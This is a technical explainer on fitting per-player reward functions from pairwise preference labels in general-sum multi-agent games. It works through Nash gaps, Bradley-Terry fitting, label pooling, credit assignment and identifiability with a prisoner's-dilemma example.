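# Learning reward functions from human preferences in general-sum multi-agent games

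## What does it mean to learn rewards for players with different interests?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives numerical rewards for its actions and shifts towards behaviour that earns more of them. A reward function sets these rewards by scoring each situation and action, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. Researchers can instead show people two examples of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to their answers. They have mostly done this for a single agent serving a single set of preferences. In a general-sum multi-agent game, several decision-makers act in the same environment and their interests partly conflict, so no single reward function describes what everyone wants. The learner has to estimate a reward function for each decision-maker, and someone then has to decide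 how to use these estimates when they conflict.

### One agent, one reward function

The single-agent method has two stages. First, a person compares pairs of behaviours, and a statistical model learns to give the preferred behaviour in each pair a higher total reward. Then the agent trains on the learned reward function as though a designer had written it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two papers published independently in 2011, and notes that later work often cites a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues as the seminal one. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came afterwards, and the method now plays a large part in training language models. Because the two stages are separate, developers can use ordinary supervised learning for the reward model, test it on its own, and let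 the agent practise on episodes that nobody has labelled. Comparing behaviours is also easier for people than demonstrating them, since the person judging does not have to be good at the task.

### The Markov game

The usual model for an environment with more than one learner is the Markov game, which Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* adopted from game theory in 1994. At each step, all $m$ players see the current state $s$ and simultaneously choose actions, which form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$, where $a_i$ is player $i$'s action. The state and joint action determine the probabilities of the next state and a reward $r_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ for each player $i$. Each player therefore has its own reward function, but its reward can depend on everyone's actions.

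A player's policy $\pi_i$ (its strategy) gives the probability of each action in each state, and $\pi$ stands for all the players' policies together. In the version of the game that most preference-learning papers use, play stops after $H$ steps, and player $i$'s value is the total reward it can expect:

$$V_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_i(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)\right].$$

The superscript is $\pi$ and not $\pi_i$ because the value depends on what the other players do. Which policy has the highest return therefore usually depends on them too. Littman used a standard single-agent method to train a policy against a random opponent in a soccer game on a four-by-five grid. The policy won 99.4% of its games against that opponent, 26.1% against one that followed hand-written rules, and none against one that he had trained specifically to beat it.

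Games differ in how the players' reward functions relate to one another. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the field, sorts algorithms by whether the setting is fully cooperative, where the players share one return; fully competitive, where the returns usually sum to zero; or mixed, where the returns are general-sum, meaning they can sum to any number. Littman studied only two players with opposite goals, and conceded that this ruled out phenomena such as cooperation. *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, a thesis summary, extended his framework to two-player general-sum games.

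If the players share one reward function, one label for each pair of behaviours is enough. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) studies this setting. Teams of language models write, code or plan trips together, and a human or AI annotator judges which of two joint efforts was better. One label is also enough in a two-player zero-sum game, because the players' preferences are opposite. In a general-sum game, one player's label does not determine another's, so the learner needs a label for each player.

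### Best responses, Nash equilibrium and the Nash gap

Ana and Ben each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a Markov game with one state and one step.

A best response is a policy that earns a player the most it can get while the others keep theirs. Writing $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except player $i$, the value of a best response is

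$$V_i^{\dagger, \pi_{-i}} = \max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i', \pi_{-i}}.$$

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies in which every player plays a best response, so nobody gains from a unilateral deviation (changing only their own strategy). Nash (1950) published the concept in a two-page note, *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives a fuller treatment and states the assumption that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others", which means that Ana and Ben cannot sign a contract.

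Learning algorithms rarely land exactly on an equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off they are. The common one is the Nash gap, which adds up what each player could gain by deviating alone:

$$\text{Nash-Gap}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[ V_i^{\dagger, \pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi} \right].$$

No term can be negative, since a player can always stay where it is, and the sum is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Here it is for the four outcomes of the game:

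| Outcome | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Most Ana can gain alone | Most Ben can gain alone | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only Ana cooperates | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Ben cooperates | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both cooperate, Ana and Ben could each raise their own reward from 3 to 5 by defecting alone, so the gap is 2 + 2 = 4. Only mutual defection has a gap of zero. Randomising does not produce another equilibrium. Suppose Ben cooperates with probability $q$. Ana then earns $3q$ on average by cooperating and $5q + (1 - q) = 1 + 4q$ by defecting. Defecting is better by $1 + q$ for every value of $q$, and the same is true for Ben, so neither cooperates with positive probability in equilibrium.

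The outcome with the largest Nash gap also has the largest total reward (6, against 2 for mutual defection). The Nash gap measures stability, and a stable outcome can be poor for everybody. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies machines that act for human principals. It shows that in a game with a single equilibrium, the principals' welfare at that equilibrium can fall short of the best achievable by an arbitrarily large amount, even when each machine shares its principal's preferences and pursues them perfectly.

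Papers in this field define an approximate equilibrium in different ways, which affects how to read their results. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls a policy an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium if the players' gains from changing strategy alone sum to at most $\epsilon$. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) instead limits each player's gain separately. Mutual cooperation between Ana and Ben meets the per-player condition at a tolerance of 2, but the summed condition only at 4.

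### Pairs of plays, one label per player

In preference learning, nobody observes the rewards. Zhang and colleagues assume a fixed dataset that the learner cannot add to. Each entry contains two joint trajectories, each recording the states and all players' actions in one play of the game, and $m$ binary labels. Label $i$ records which play is better for player $i$. Zhang and colleagues describe the noise in the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a label is more likely to be correct the more the player's total reward differs between the two plays. Each comparison provides little information, since it gives only one binary answer per player about two whole plays, whereas a single play of fifty steps would ordinarily give fifty rewards for each player.

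Without noise, Ana and Ben might produce the following two entries. The first compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and both players label cooperation as better. The second compares mutual cooperation with the play in which only Ana defects. Ana labels her defection as better (5 against 3), while Ben labels cooperation as better (3 against 0).

The players' labels agree in the first entry, but they don't show whether either player would deviate, because both actions changed at once. In the second, only Ana's action changed, so her label shows that she gains by deviating. Ben's label on the same pair shows that her defection leaves him worse off. This doesn't affect the equilibrium, because Ben doesn't control Ana's action, but it matters a great deal for choosing a fair or efficient outcome for the two of them.

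In *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback*, Barakat (2026) has each player compare only pairs of its own actions while the opponents' actions stay fixed, and notes that best responses and equilibria without randomisation depend on these preferences alone. For Ana and Ben, four such comparisons are enough, because each player only has to say whether defecting is better when the other cooperates and whether it is better when the other defects. Whether a dataset of joint trajectories contains pairs this informative depends on who played the recorded games.

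### Who states the preference

The phrase "player $i$'s label" leaves open who gives it, and there are at least three possibilities.

Players may report their own preferences. *Learning generalized Nash equilibria from pairwise preferences* (Krupa and Bemporad, 2026) describes a method in which each decision-maker repeatedly says which of two of its own decisions it prefers, given what the others have decided. A player presumably knows its own interests best, but it may not answer honestly because it has a stake in what the learner concludes.

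The label may instead come from a principal, the person on whose behalf a player acts. Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road for a passenger. The car's built-in objective may favour the motorway while the passenger prefers the beachfront road. If the passenger provides the labels, the learned reward function describes the passenger's preferences, and a car trained on it should learn to act on them. If the labels came from the car's existing objective, the learned reward function would reproduce the mismatch.

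The third possibility is an outside judge, such as the annotator in the work of Liu and colleagues. A judge has less reason to lie but has to guess what each player wants. The judge may also answer a different question from the one intended. Asked only which play is better, a judge who adds up the rewards would prefer mutual cooperation (total 6) to Ana's lone defection (total 5). That verdict is reasonable for the pair but wrong as a label for Ana, and a learner trained on it would learn a reward that gives her no motive to defect.

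In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues simulated the labels from the game's true rewards instead of collecting them from people, so the experiments don't address this question.

### Three tasks

Given such data, a learner could be trying to do any of three things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The first is to estimate each player's reward function. Success here means predicting how a player would judge plays that nobody has yet compared.

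The second task is to find an equilibrium under the estimated rewards. The solution should have a small Nash gap under the players' true rewards, which the learner never observes. Nika and colleagues therefore compute optimistic and pessimistic estimates of each player's value and search for the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap. The second task does not always require fully solving the first. Krupa and Bemporad fit a function for each player that only has to classify that player's preferences correctly near an equilibrium, rather than match the real objective everywhere.

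The third task is to choose an outcome for the group. This requires a social welfare function, which is a rule that combines everyone's rewards into one score. Preference data doesn't provide this rule, no matter how much is collected.

In Ana and Ben's game, the last two tasks have different answers, even for a learner with perfect estimates of both reward functions. It would return mutual defection if asked for an equilibrium, and mutual cooperation if asked for the highest total. Mutual cooperation would not be stable unless something stopped the two of them from deviating. Zhang and colleagues' paper contains both kinds of target. Its theorems concern Nash equilibria, but its practical algorithm standardises the players' predicted rewards, adds them together and trains the players to maximise the sum (with a penalty for straying from the data). That is a choice on behalf of the group,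 and in a game like Ana and Ben's it would not lead to the equilibrium that the theorems describe.

### A small literature

Zhang and colleagues write that they "initiate the study" of the subject and define its task as identifying a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game from a fixed dataset that contains only preferences. Their claim to be first seems fair for that narrow task. Sourbut and colleagues cite research on eliciting preferences in general-sum games that goes back to 2001, though not in this form.

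Little work has followed. *O-MAPL* (2025), which trains several agents' policies directly from trajectory preferences without an explicit reward model, refers to "only a few recent studies" of preference-based learning with multiple agents. Nika and colleagues call the research "remarkably limited", and in September 2026 Liu and colleagues still described extending preference learning to multi-agent systems as underexplored. Related work also tends to change the problem. Liu and colleagues remove the conflict of interest, while Krupa and Bemporad, like Barakat, replace recorded plays of a Markov game with direct questions about a player's own decisions. Of these later papers, only the one by Nika and colleagues keeps the whole set-up, with several reward functions, a fixed set of joint trajectories, one label per player and an equilibrium as the goal.

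## How is a reward function fitted for each player?

Preference learning infers rewards from labels. The learner assumes a rule for how a player's rewards produce that player's labels, then searches for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. In a general-sum game, it repeats this for each player, using the same recorded plays but that player's own labels.

### From rewards to labels and back

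Let $\tau$ and $\tau'$ be two joint trajectories, and let $R_i(\tau) = \sum_h r_i(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)$ be player $i$'s total reward over $\tau$, also called its return. The Bradley–Terry model, which Zhang and colleagues and Nika and colleagues both assume, gives the probability that player $i$'s label favours $\tau$:

$$P(\tau \succ_i \tau') = \frac{e^{R_i(\tau)}}{e^{R_i(\tau)} + e^{R_i(\tau')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[R_i(\tau) - R_i(\tau')]}}.$$

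The probability of each label depends only on the difference between the two returns. If the returns are equal, each label has probability 1/2, and as the difference grows, the probability that the labeller prefers the larger return approaches 1. Kaufmann and colleagues derive the formula from a labeller who perceives each return with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. Gumbel-distributed errors give exactly this formula. Other distributions give different formulas, but researchers favour this one largely because it is easy to compute with.

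Ana gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, so she prefers cooperation with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.88$. The learner has only her labels and uses them to estimate the difference between the two rewards. If 881 of 1,000 labels favour cooperation, the estimate is the log-odds, $\ln(881/119) = 2.00$, with a standard error of about 0.1.

Larger reward differences are harder to measure. Ana gets 5 if she alone defects and 0 if Ben alone defects, so about 993 of 1,000 labels should favour her own defection. That count gives an estimate of 4.95, but one label more or less would move it by about 0.15. If all 1,000 labels agreed, there would be no finite estimate, because the likelihood would keep rising as the difference grew. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) avoids this by adding a small penalty on the squared size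 of the rewards, which guarantees a single best fit.

Real datasets rarely contain the same pair 1,000 times, so the learner needs a reward function that carries information from one pair to another. In their theory, Zhang and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in known features of the state and joint action. A play's return is then $\theta_i^\top \psi(\tau)$, where $\psi(\tau)$ collects the features of the whole play and $\theta_i$ holds player $i$'s unknown weights. Write $y_i^n = 1$ if player $i$'s label on the $n$-th pair favours $\tau_n$, and $-1$ if it favours $\tau_n'$. The maximum-likelihood fit minimises

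$$L_i(\theta_i) = -\sum_{n} \log \sigma\!\left( y_i^n \, \theta_i^\top \left[\psi(\tau_n) - \psi(\tau_n')\right] \right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two plays' features, without an intercept. In Ana and Ben's game, the features could record which of the four outcomes occurred. The fitted weights would then be the player's four payoffs, up to a constant that cancels from every comparison. Practical systems usually replace the linear function with a neural network and keep the same loss. Nika and colleagues keep the same model of honest labels but change the fitting procedure to tolerate corrupted labels.

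### Why the labels must stay separate

It might seem wasteful to fit Ana's and Ben's rewards separately when a single fit could use twice as many labels. The table shows what happens if the learner pools equal numbers of labels from both. (The two pairs left out mirror the last two rows, with the players swapped.)

| First play against second play | Ana favours the first | Ben favours the first | Pooled labels |
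|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate, against both defect | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Only Ana defects, against only Ben defects | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| Both cooperate, against only Ana defects | 12% | 95% | 54% |
| Only Ana defects, against both defect | 98% | 27% | 63% |

In the second row, Ana and Ben each favour their own lone defection over the other's by 5. The pooled labels split evenly, so a shared reward function scores the two outcomes as equal, although both players have a strong preference. More labels would only make this estimate more certain.

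The other rows show that pooling also changes the game. A single reward function fitted to all the pairs puts mutual cooperation 0.39 above a lone defection and mutual defection 0.78 below it. If both players had this reward, each would do better by cooperating whatever the other did, so mutual cooperation would be the only equilibrium. The pooled reward therefore implies that neither player wants to deviate from mutual cooperation, when in fact both do.

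Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled labels ranks each option by its average probability of beating the others, which can differ from ranking by average reward. Players who supply more labels also have more influence on the shared reward. If Ana gave 80% of the labels on the second row's pair, the shared reward would be 1.36 higher when she defects alone than when Ben does. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns to say less about grants for low-income students because most of the customers rating it are well off.

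Kaufmann and colleagues note that most work with several labellers still fits a single reward function. This may be acceptable when labellers disagree about one shared task, but an equilibrium depends on what each player would gain by deviating, which a shared reward function cannot represent. The players can still share a neural network if it makes a separate prediction for each of them. Zhang and colleagues' loss has a separate term for each player.

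### Which step earned the reward

A label compares two totals and contains no direct information about the steps that produced them. Researchers call the problem of dividing a total among steps credit assignment. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Overcooked, a game in which two players gather ingredients, cook dishes and serve them over 400 steps. One reward function might give points for cooking a dish and another for serving it. A complete cycle includes both, so the two functions give very similar returns, and comparisons of whole plays can hardly distinguish them.

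More generally, two reward functions fit the labels equally well whenever they give the same difference in return for every recorded pair. This leaves less choice of reward function when the same state and joint action recur in many plays, because the function must give them the same reward each time. It leaves more choice when states rarely repeat, or when the reward function can vary with the time step, as it can in Zhang and colleagues' theory.

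Two reward functions that agree on the recorded plays can disagree on new ones. Suppose one Overcooked player cooks a dish and the other then refuses to serve it. This play earns a reward if the function rewards cooking, but not if it rewards serving. The problem matters particularly in games because the learner has to evaluate unilateral deviations, which may separate steps that always occurred together in the data. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) describes the same failure for single agents, where the returns are correct but the rewards within each trajectory are wrong, and the reward function generalises badly.

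Asking people to compare short segments instead of whole plays would narrow down where the reward came from, but it may also change what they judge. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence that differences in regret predict people's labels on segments better than differences in total reward do. Regret measures how far the actions fell short of the best available ones. For example, a segment in which a player sets up a winning move but hasn't yet scored has little reward but also little regret. In a game, a regret model would also have to specify what the other players are expected to do, since the best available action depends on it. *Repairing Reward Functions* uses whole trajectories, even though this makes credit assignment harder. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries training people in a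 grid world to judge segments by either total reward or regret.

### Penalising jumps between steps

Zhang and colleagues found that maximum likelihood alone tended to concentrate most of a play's total reward on a few steps. The likelihood doesn't rule this out, because putting the whole total on the last step fits the labels as well as spreading it out. But a reinforcement-learning algorithm gets almost no guidance until the end of the play if the whole total is on the last step.

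A reward model may also learn a shortcut. Expert teams often follow a fixed routine from the start of a play, such as a particular exchange of signals. If experts win most comparisons, the model can predict the labels by detecting the routine, and players trained on that model would learn to perform the routine instead of the task.

Their remedy is to add a penalty on changes in predicted reward between adjacent steps:

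$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \sigma\big(y_i\,[\hat{R}_i(\tau) - \hat{R}_i(\tau')]\big)\right] + \frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal{D}}(\hat{r})}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{h=2}^{H} \big\| \hat{r}_h - \hat{r}_{h-1} \big\|^2\right].$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters, $\hat{r}_h$ for the rewards it predicts for the players at step $h$, and $\hat{R}_i$ for player $i$'s predicted return. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, summed over players. The second is the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Dividing by the variance of the predicted rewards adjusts the penalty to their scale.

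Suppose a play has five steps and one player's total reward is 10. Before scaling, the penalty is 0 if every step gets 2, 100 if the last step gets all 10, and 200 if the middle step does. All three splits have the same return and therefore the same likelihood, so fitting favors the even split, which has the lowest penalty.

The penalty therefore adds an assumption that isn't in the labels, that rewards change gradually. This is reasonable when a reward depends on something like distance from a target, but wrong when it comes from an event. In Zhang and colleagues' pursuit game, Tag, the pursuers score only when they catch their prey, but a smoothed reward also gives them credit for the steps before and after. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch with such "pulse-like" rewards. They set $\alpha$ to 1 in three of their environments but to 0.001 in Overcooked, and the measured benefit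 varied between environments.

Smoothing can also distort incentives. Suppose Ana and Ben play their game several times. Whenever the outcome changes from one round to the next, the penalty pulls the estimated payoffs of the two outcomes closer together. The differences between those payoffs include what each player gains by defecting, so a strong penalty makes defecting look less profitable than it is.

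The penalty discourages shortcuts that rely on a brief opening signal, which produces a jump in the predicted reward, but not those that rely on a feature present at every step, which produces no jump. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) gives an example from simulated traffic. A model trained to distinguish human driving from generated driving was right 83% of the time, but it relied heavily on how smooth the vehicles' paths were. It gave a human-like scene with zigzag paths a 0.19 chance of being preferred, and an unrealistic scene with smooth paths 0.88. Penalising jumps in reward would not obviously have helped. Accuracy on held-out labels does not expose the problem either. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports learned rewards that predicted unseen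 labels well but still led to poor policies on three benchmark tasks.

Fitted rewards can also be too flat instead of too spiky. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that when a single robot learned to close a box, the standard fit gave nearly flat rewards that missed the steps that mattered. A smoothness penalty would not fix this. They argue that the loss stops pushing two returns apart once the preferred play scores higher. The push actually weakens rather than stops, because the loss's gradient with respect to the difference in returns shrinks in magnitude from 0.5 when the returns are equal to 0.12 when the preferred return is higher by 2.

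Gao and colleagues instead give more weight to steps that resemble an expert demonstration. With 100 labels and one demonstration, a robot's success rate on one task rose from 1.6% to 46.8%. The method has a problem in general-sum games, because an expert's move may be good only against the opponents the expert was facing at the time.

### What the reward model has to see

Ana's reward depends on what Ben does, so her reward model must take both players' actions as input. A model that took only Ana's action would give the same score to mutual cooperation and to the outcome where only Ben defects, because Ana cooperates in both. It would predict a 50% chance that she prefers mutual cooperation, although 95% of her labels for that pair favour it.

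In this game such a model could still learn that Ana should defect, because defecting is better for her whatever Ben does. It would fail if she wanted to meet Ben at one of two cafés, because her best choice would depend on his and the model could only give each café a fixed score. In a one-step game with a single state, if a player's reward function depends only on their own action, their best response can't depend on what anyone else does.

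Leaving the other players' actions out of the reward model matters less in games with several steps, because the state may already show what the others have done. If a player loses reward for colliding with another, a model given everyone's positions can detect the collision without the other player's action. Zhang and colleagues use the joint action in their theory and smoothness penalty, but in their description of the implementation, the network scores the state together with a player's own action. That may be adequate when positions carry most of the information, but it doesn't match the general model in the theorems. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, define each agent's reward on the full state and joint action because an agent's contribution depends on what the others are doing.

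Including everyone's actions greatly increases the number of action combinations the reward function has to cover. With six players and five actions each, every state has 15,625 joint actions, compared with five actions for one player, and the dataset will contain few of these combinations.

The reward model can also use information that the players don't have. Mu and colleagues train with the full state, while each agent acts only on its own observations. In one of Zhang and colleagues' environments, only the other agent knows each agent's target, so a reward model limited to one agent's observations couldn't determine whether that agent had reached its target. Some rewards also depend on the past. If Ana minds Ben's defection more when he had promised to cooperate, the state has to include the promise, or the model needs a memory. Kaufmann and colleagues describe reward models that use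 recurrent networks or transformers for this.

### Judging from one player's standpoint

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that whoever labels for Ana watches the whole joint trajectory, adds up what each moment was worth to her, and ignores what it was worth to Ben. If Ana cares how Ben does, that concern belongs in her reward. But if an outside judge's sympathy for Ben affects the labels, the reward fitted for Ana will include that sympathy as if it were hers, because the labels look the same in both cases.

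A judge can change the game even by giving the other player's reward less than equal weight. Suppose the judge adds a fraction $w$ of Ben's payoff to Ana's. When Ben defects, cooperating is worth $5w$ to Ana and defecting is worth $1 + w$, so cooperating looks better once $w$ exceeds 1/4. When Ben cooperates, the values are $3 + 3w$ and 5, so cooperating looks better once $w$ exceeds 2/3. If both players' labels contain the same error, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium of the learned game once $w$ exceeds 1/4.

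Watching several players at once is also hard. In the traffic study, five people ranked 500 pairs of simulated scenes by how realistic they were, and took longer when there were more vehicles. Mu and colleagues expect whole-team comparisons to overload labellers and produce errors, so they give each agent its own teacher. But these teachers judge an agent's contribution to a common goal, not what the agent itself wants.

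People's preferences may also depend on their beliefs about things the recording doesn't show. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which three groups of 46 participants compared videos of a simulated self-driving car. Changing what participants believed about the car's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In a game, a labeller could hold such beliefs about every player, for example that Ben will retaliate after the recording ends.

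Zhang and colleagues' simulated labels avoid all these problems because they follow the Bradley–Terry model by construction. They also contain little noise. With the default settings, when two returns differ by one standard deviation, the label is correct 99.3% of the time. Human labellers are much less consistent. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language-model project in which labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, even after screening.

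## How much of a player's reward can comparisons and choices reveal?

Even with unlimited data, a learner may be unable to tell which of several reward functions a player has. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it. Preferences never fully identify a reward function, but a learner needs only part of it to find an equilibrium, and more to choose an outcome for the group. How much the data reveal also depends on whether players state their preferences or only act on them.

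### What stated comparisons leave open

In the Bradley–Terry model, a constant added to all of a player's returns cancels in every comparison, so the same comparisons fit payoffs for Ana of 3, 0, 5 and 1 or of 103, 100, 105 and 101 equally well. This ambiguity is harmless because the constant doesn't change the equilibria or the ranking of outcomes by total reward.

Equilibria also don't depend on how a reward function divides a play's return among its steps, as long as the return is right for every possible play. Credit assignment causes errors because a dataset contains only some of those plays.

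The scale of the rewards is harder to recover. The formula used so far assumes a fixed amount of noise, and a more general version gives player $i$'s labeller a noise parameter $b_i$:

$$P(\tau \succ_i \tau') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b_i [R_i(\tau) - R_i(\tau')]}}.$$

The labeller answers at random when $b_i = 0$ and picks the better play more reliably as $b_i$ grows. Because $b_i$ only appears multiplied by the difference in returns, the labels reveal $b_i R_i$, not $R_i$ itself. If Ana's labeller has $b = 0.5$, 73% of labels favour mutual cooperation over mutual defection, compared with 88% at $b = 1$. A learner that assumes $b = 1$ then estimates the difference in returns as 1 instead of 2. A labeller with $b = 1$ would favour cooperation just as often if Ana's rewards were half as large.

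More labels don't help, because they only improve the estimate of the product. The learner needs at least one pair whose reward difference it knows from another source, such as two plays that differ only in a known payment to Ana. Without that, nobody can tell whether Ana's stakes are larger than Ben's, which is a problem for group decisions (discussed in a later section).

The distortion can be worse if the noise varies among one player's labels. Suppose two people label for Ana, one with $b = 0.5$ and the other with $b = 2$, and each supplies half the labels for every pair. A true difference of 2 then gives an estimate of 1.79, and a true difference of 4 gives 2.76. The larger difference is twice the smaller, but its estimate is only about 1.5 times as large. Unlike a uniform rescaling, this error can move equilibria in which players randomise, because those equilibria depend on such ratios.

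### Different rewards, same equilibria

Two games are strategically equivalent if the players' rewards differ but their incentives to deviate are the same. In a one-step game, this allows a larger change than adding a constant. Replace each player's reward with

$$r_i'(\mathbf{a}) = \lambda_i \, r_i(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) + t_i(\mathbf{a}_{-i}), \qquad \lambda_i > 0,$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions, $\lambda_i$ is any positive number and $t_i$ is any function of those actions. When Ana considers changing her own action, Ben's stays as it is, so $t_i$ has the same value before and after and cancels out. Her gain from deviating is multiplied by $\lambda_i$, which doesn't change its sign. Every Nash equilibrium therefore survives and no new ones appear. As Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, note, the same is true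 of correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying.

For example, subtract 5 from each player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates:

| Outcome | Original payoffs (Ana, Ben) | Altered payoffs (Ana, Ben) | Nash gap in both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | −2, −2 | 4 |
| Only Ana cooperates | 0, 5 | 0, 0 | 1 |
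| Only Ben cooperates | 5, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

Each player still gains 2 by defecting when the other cooperates and 1 when the other defects, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. In the original game, Ana and Ben both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but in the altered game mutual defection is the best outcome for both.

Labels on Ana's own deviations can't distinguish the two games, because in both she favours defecting in 88% of labels when Ben cooperates and in 73% when he defects. These labels are enough to find the equilibrium, but not to choose the outcome with the highest total reward, which is mutual cooperation in the original game and mutual defection in the altered one. A comparison in which Ben's action also changes would distinguish the games, since Ana favours mutual cooperation over mutual defection 88% of the time in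 the original game and 5% of the time in the altered one.

In larger games, judging outcomes for the group takes many such comparisons. With six players and five actions each, the other five players have 3,125 combinations of actions. Comparing Ana's own actions within each combination takes at least 12,500 different pairs and reveals all her incentives to deviate. Putting all 15,625 outcomes on one scale takes another 3,124 pairs to link the combinations. If the reward function has known features, learning it could take far fewer comparisons.

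The rule can fail in a Markov game, because a player's action can affect what the others do later. Suppose Ana and Ben play twice, and Ben cooperates in the first round and then copies Ana's first move. With the original payoffs, Ana does best by cooperating and then defecting, which earns her 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. With the altered payoffs, those totals become −2 + 0 = −2 and 0 + 1 = 1, so her best response is now to defect twice. The altered payoffs penalize her when Ben cooperates, which gives her a reason to discourage his cooperation. For the rule to hold over several steps, the added term must be one that the player's own policy can't influence.

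Rescaling preserves exact equilibria but can affect approximate ones. If the learned rewards are half their true size, each player seems to gain only 1 by defecting from mutual cooperation, when the true gain is 2. A learner that tolerates gains of up to 1 per player would therefore accept mutual cooperation. Unequal scales can also change which of two strategies looks closer to equilibrium. The two outcomes where only one player defects both have a Nash gap of 1, but if Ana's learned rewards are twice their true size, the gap becomes 2 when only she cooperates and stays at 1 when only Ben does. Adding $t_i$ causes neither problem because it doesn't change the size of any gain.

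### Rewards inferred from equilibrium play

Choices are often easier to collect than stated preferences, since people and machines make them anyway. Inverse game theory studies how to infer players' rewards from their behaviour. The simplest approach is to assume that the observed play is an equilibrium and look for rewards that would make it one.

Far too many rewards are consistent with the observed behaviour. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) point out in *Computational Rationalization* that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour look rational. The same is true of any constant reward, since no player can gain by deviating when all outcomes are worth the same. Even if the observer rules out constant rewards, seeing Ana and Ben both defect only shows that neither gains by cooperating alone. It doesn't show what either would do if the other cooperated, so mutual cooperation might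 be a second equilibrium they happen not to play.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the set of all rewards that fit an observed equilibrium. Their example is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. The game has one equilibrium in which both hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare. If an observer sees both hunt stag, four of the eight payoffs could be anything. Some rewards that fit would stop hare-hunting from being an equilibrium, and others would create new equilibria in which one player hunts stag and the other hare. A policy trained on such rewards could fail badly in the real game. They propose measuring this failure by the most that any single player could gain, under the true rewards, by deviating from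 the policy.

Waugh and colleagues respond to this ambiguity by predicting behaviour without first settling on one reward function. They require a prediction to give the players no more incentive to deviate than the observed behaviour does, under every reward function in a broad family. Among the predictions that meet this requirement, they choose the most random, to assume as little as possible beyond the data. The method can forecast play in a new game with the same features, but a forecast doesn't show which outcome the players would like best.

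Researchers can also restrict the rewards in advance, which adds information that the behaviour doesn't provide. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each player's payoff function has a known form with some unknown parameters. One optimiser chooses parameters that make the observed play stable, while an opposing one looks for profitable deviations. Suppose Ana's reward is assumed to be her own payoff plus $w$ times Ben's. If both defect, she must get at least as much from defecting, $1 + w$, as she would from cooperating, $5w$, so $w$ is at most 1/4. The constant reward is now ruled out, but only by the assumed form.

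Equilibria in which players randomise reveal somewhat more, but each player's behaviour reveals the other's rewards. Suppose Ana and Ben want to meet at one of two cafés. Joining Ben instead of going to the other café makes Ana better off by 2 if he is at the first café and by 1 if he is at the second. If Ben goes to the first café with probability $q$, Ana is willing to randomise only if her expected gains from the two cafés balance, which means $2q = 1 - q$, so $q = 1/3$. Ben's frequencies therefore reveal the ratio of Ana's gains, and hers reveal the ratio of his.

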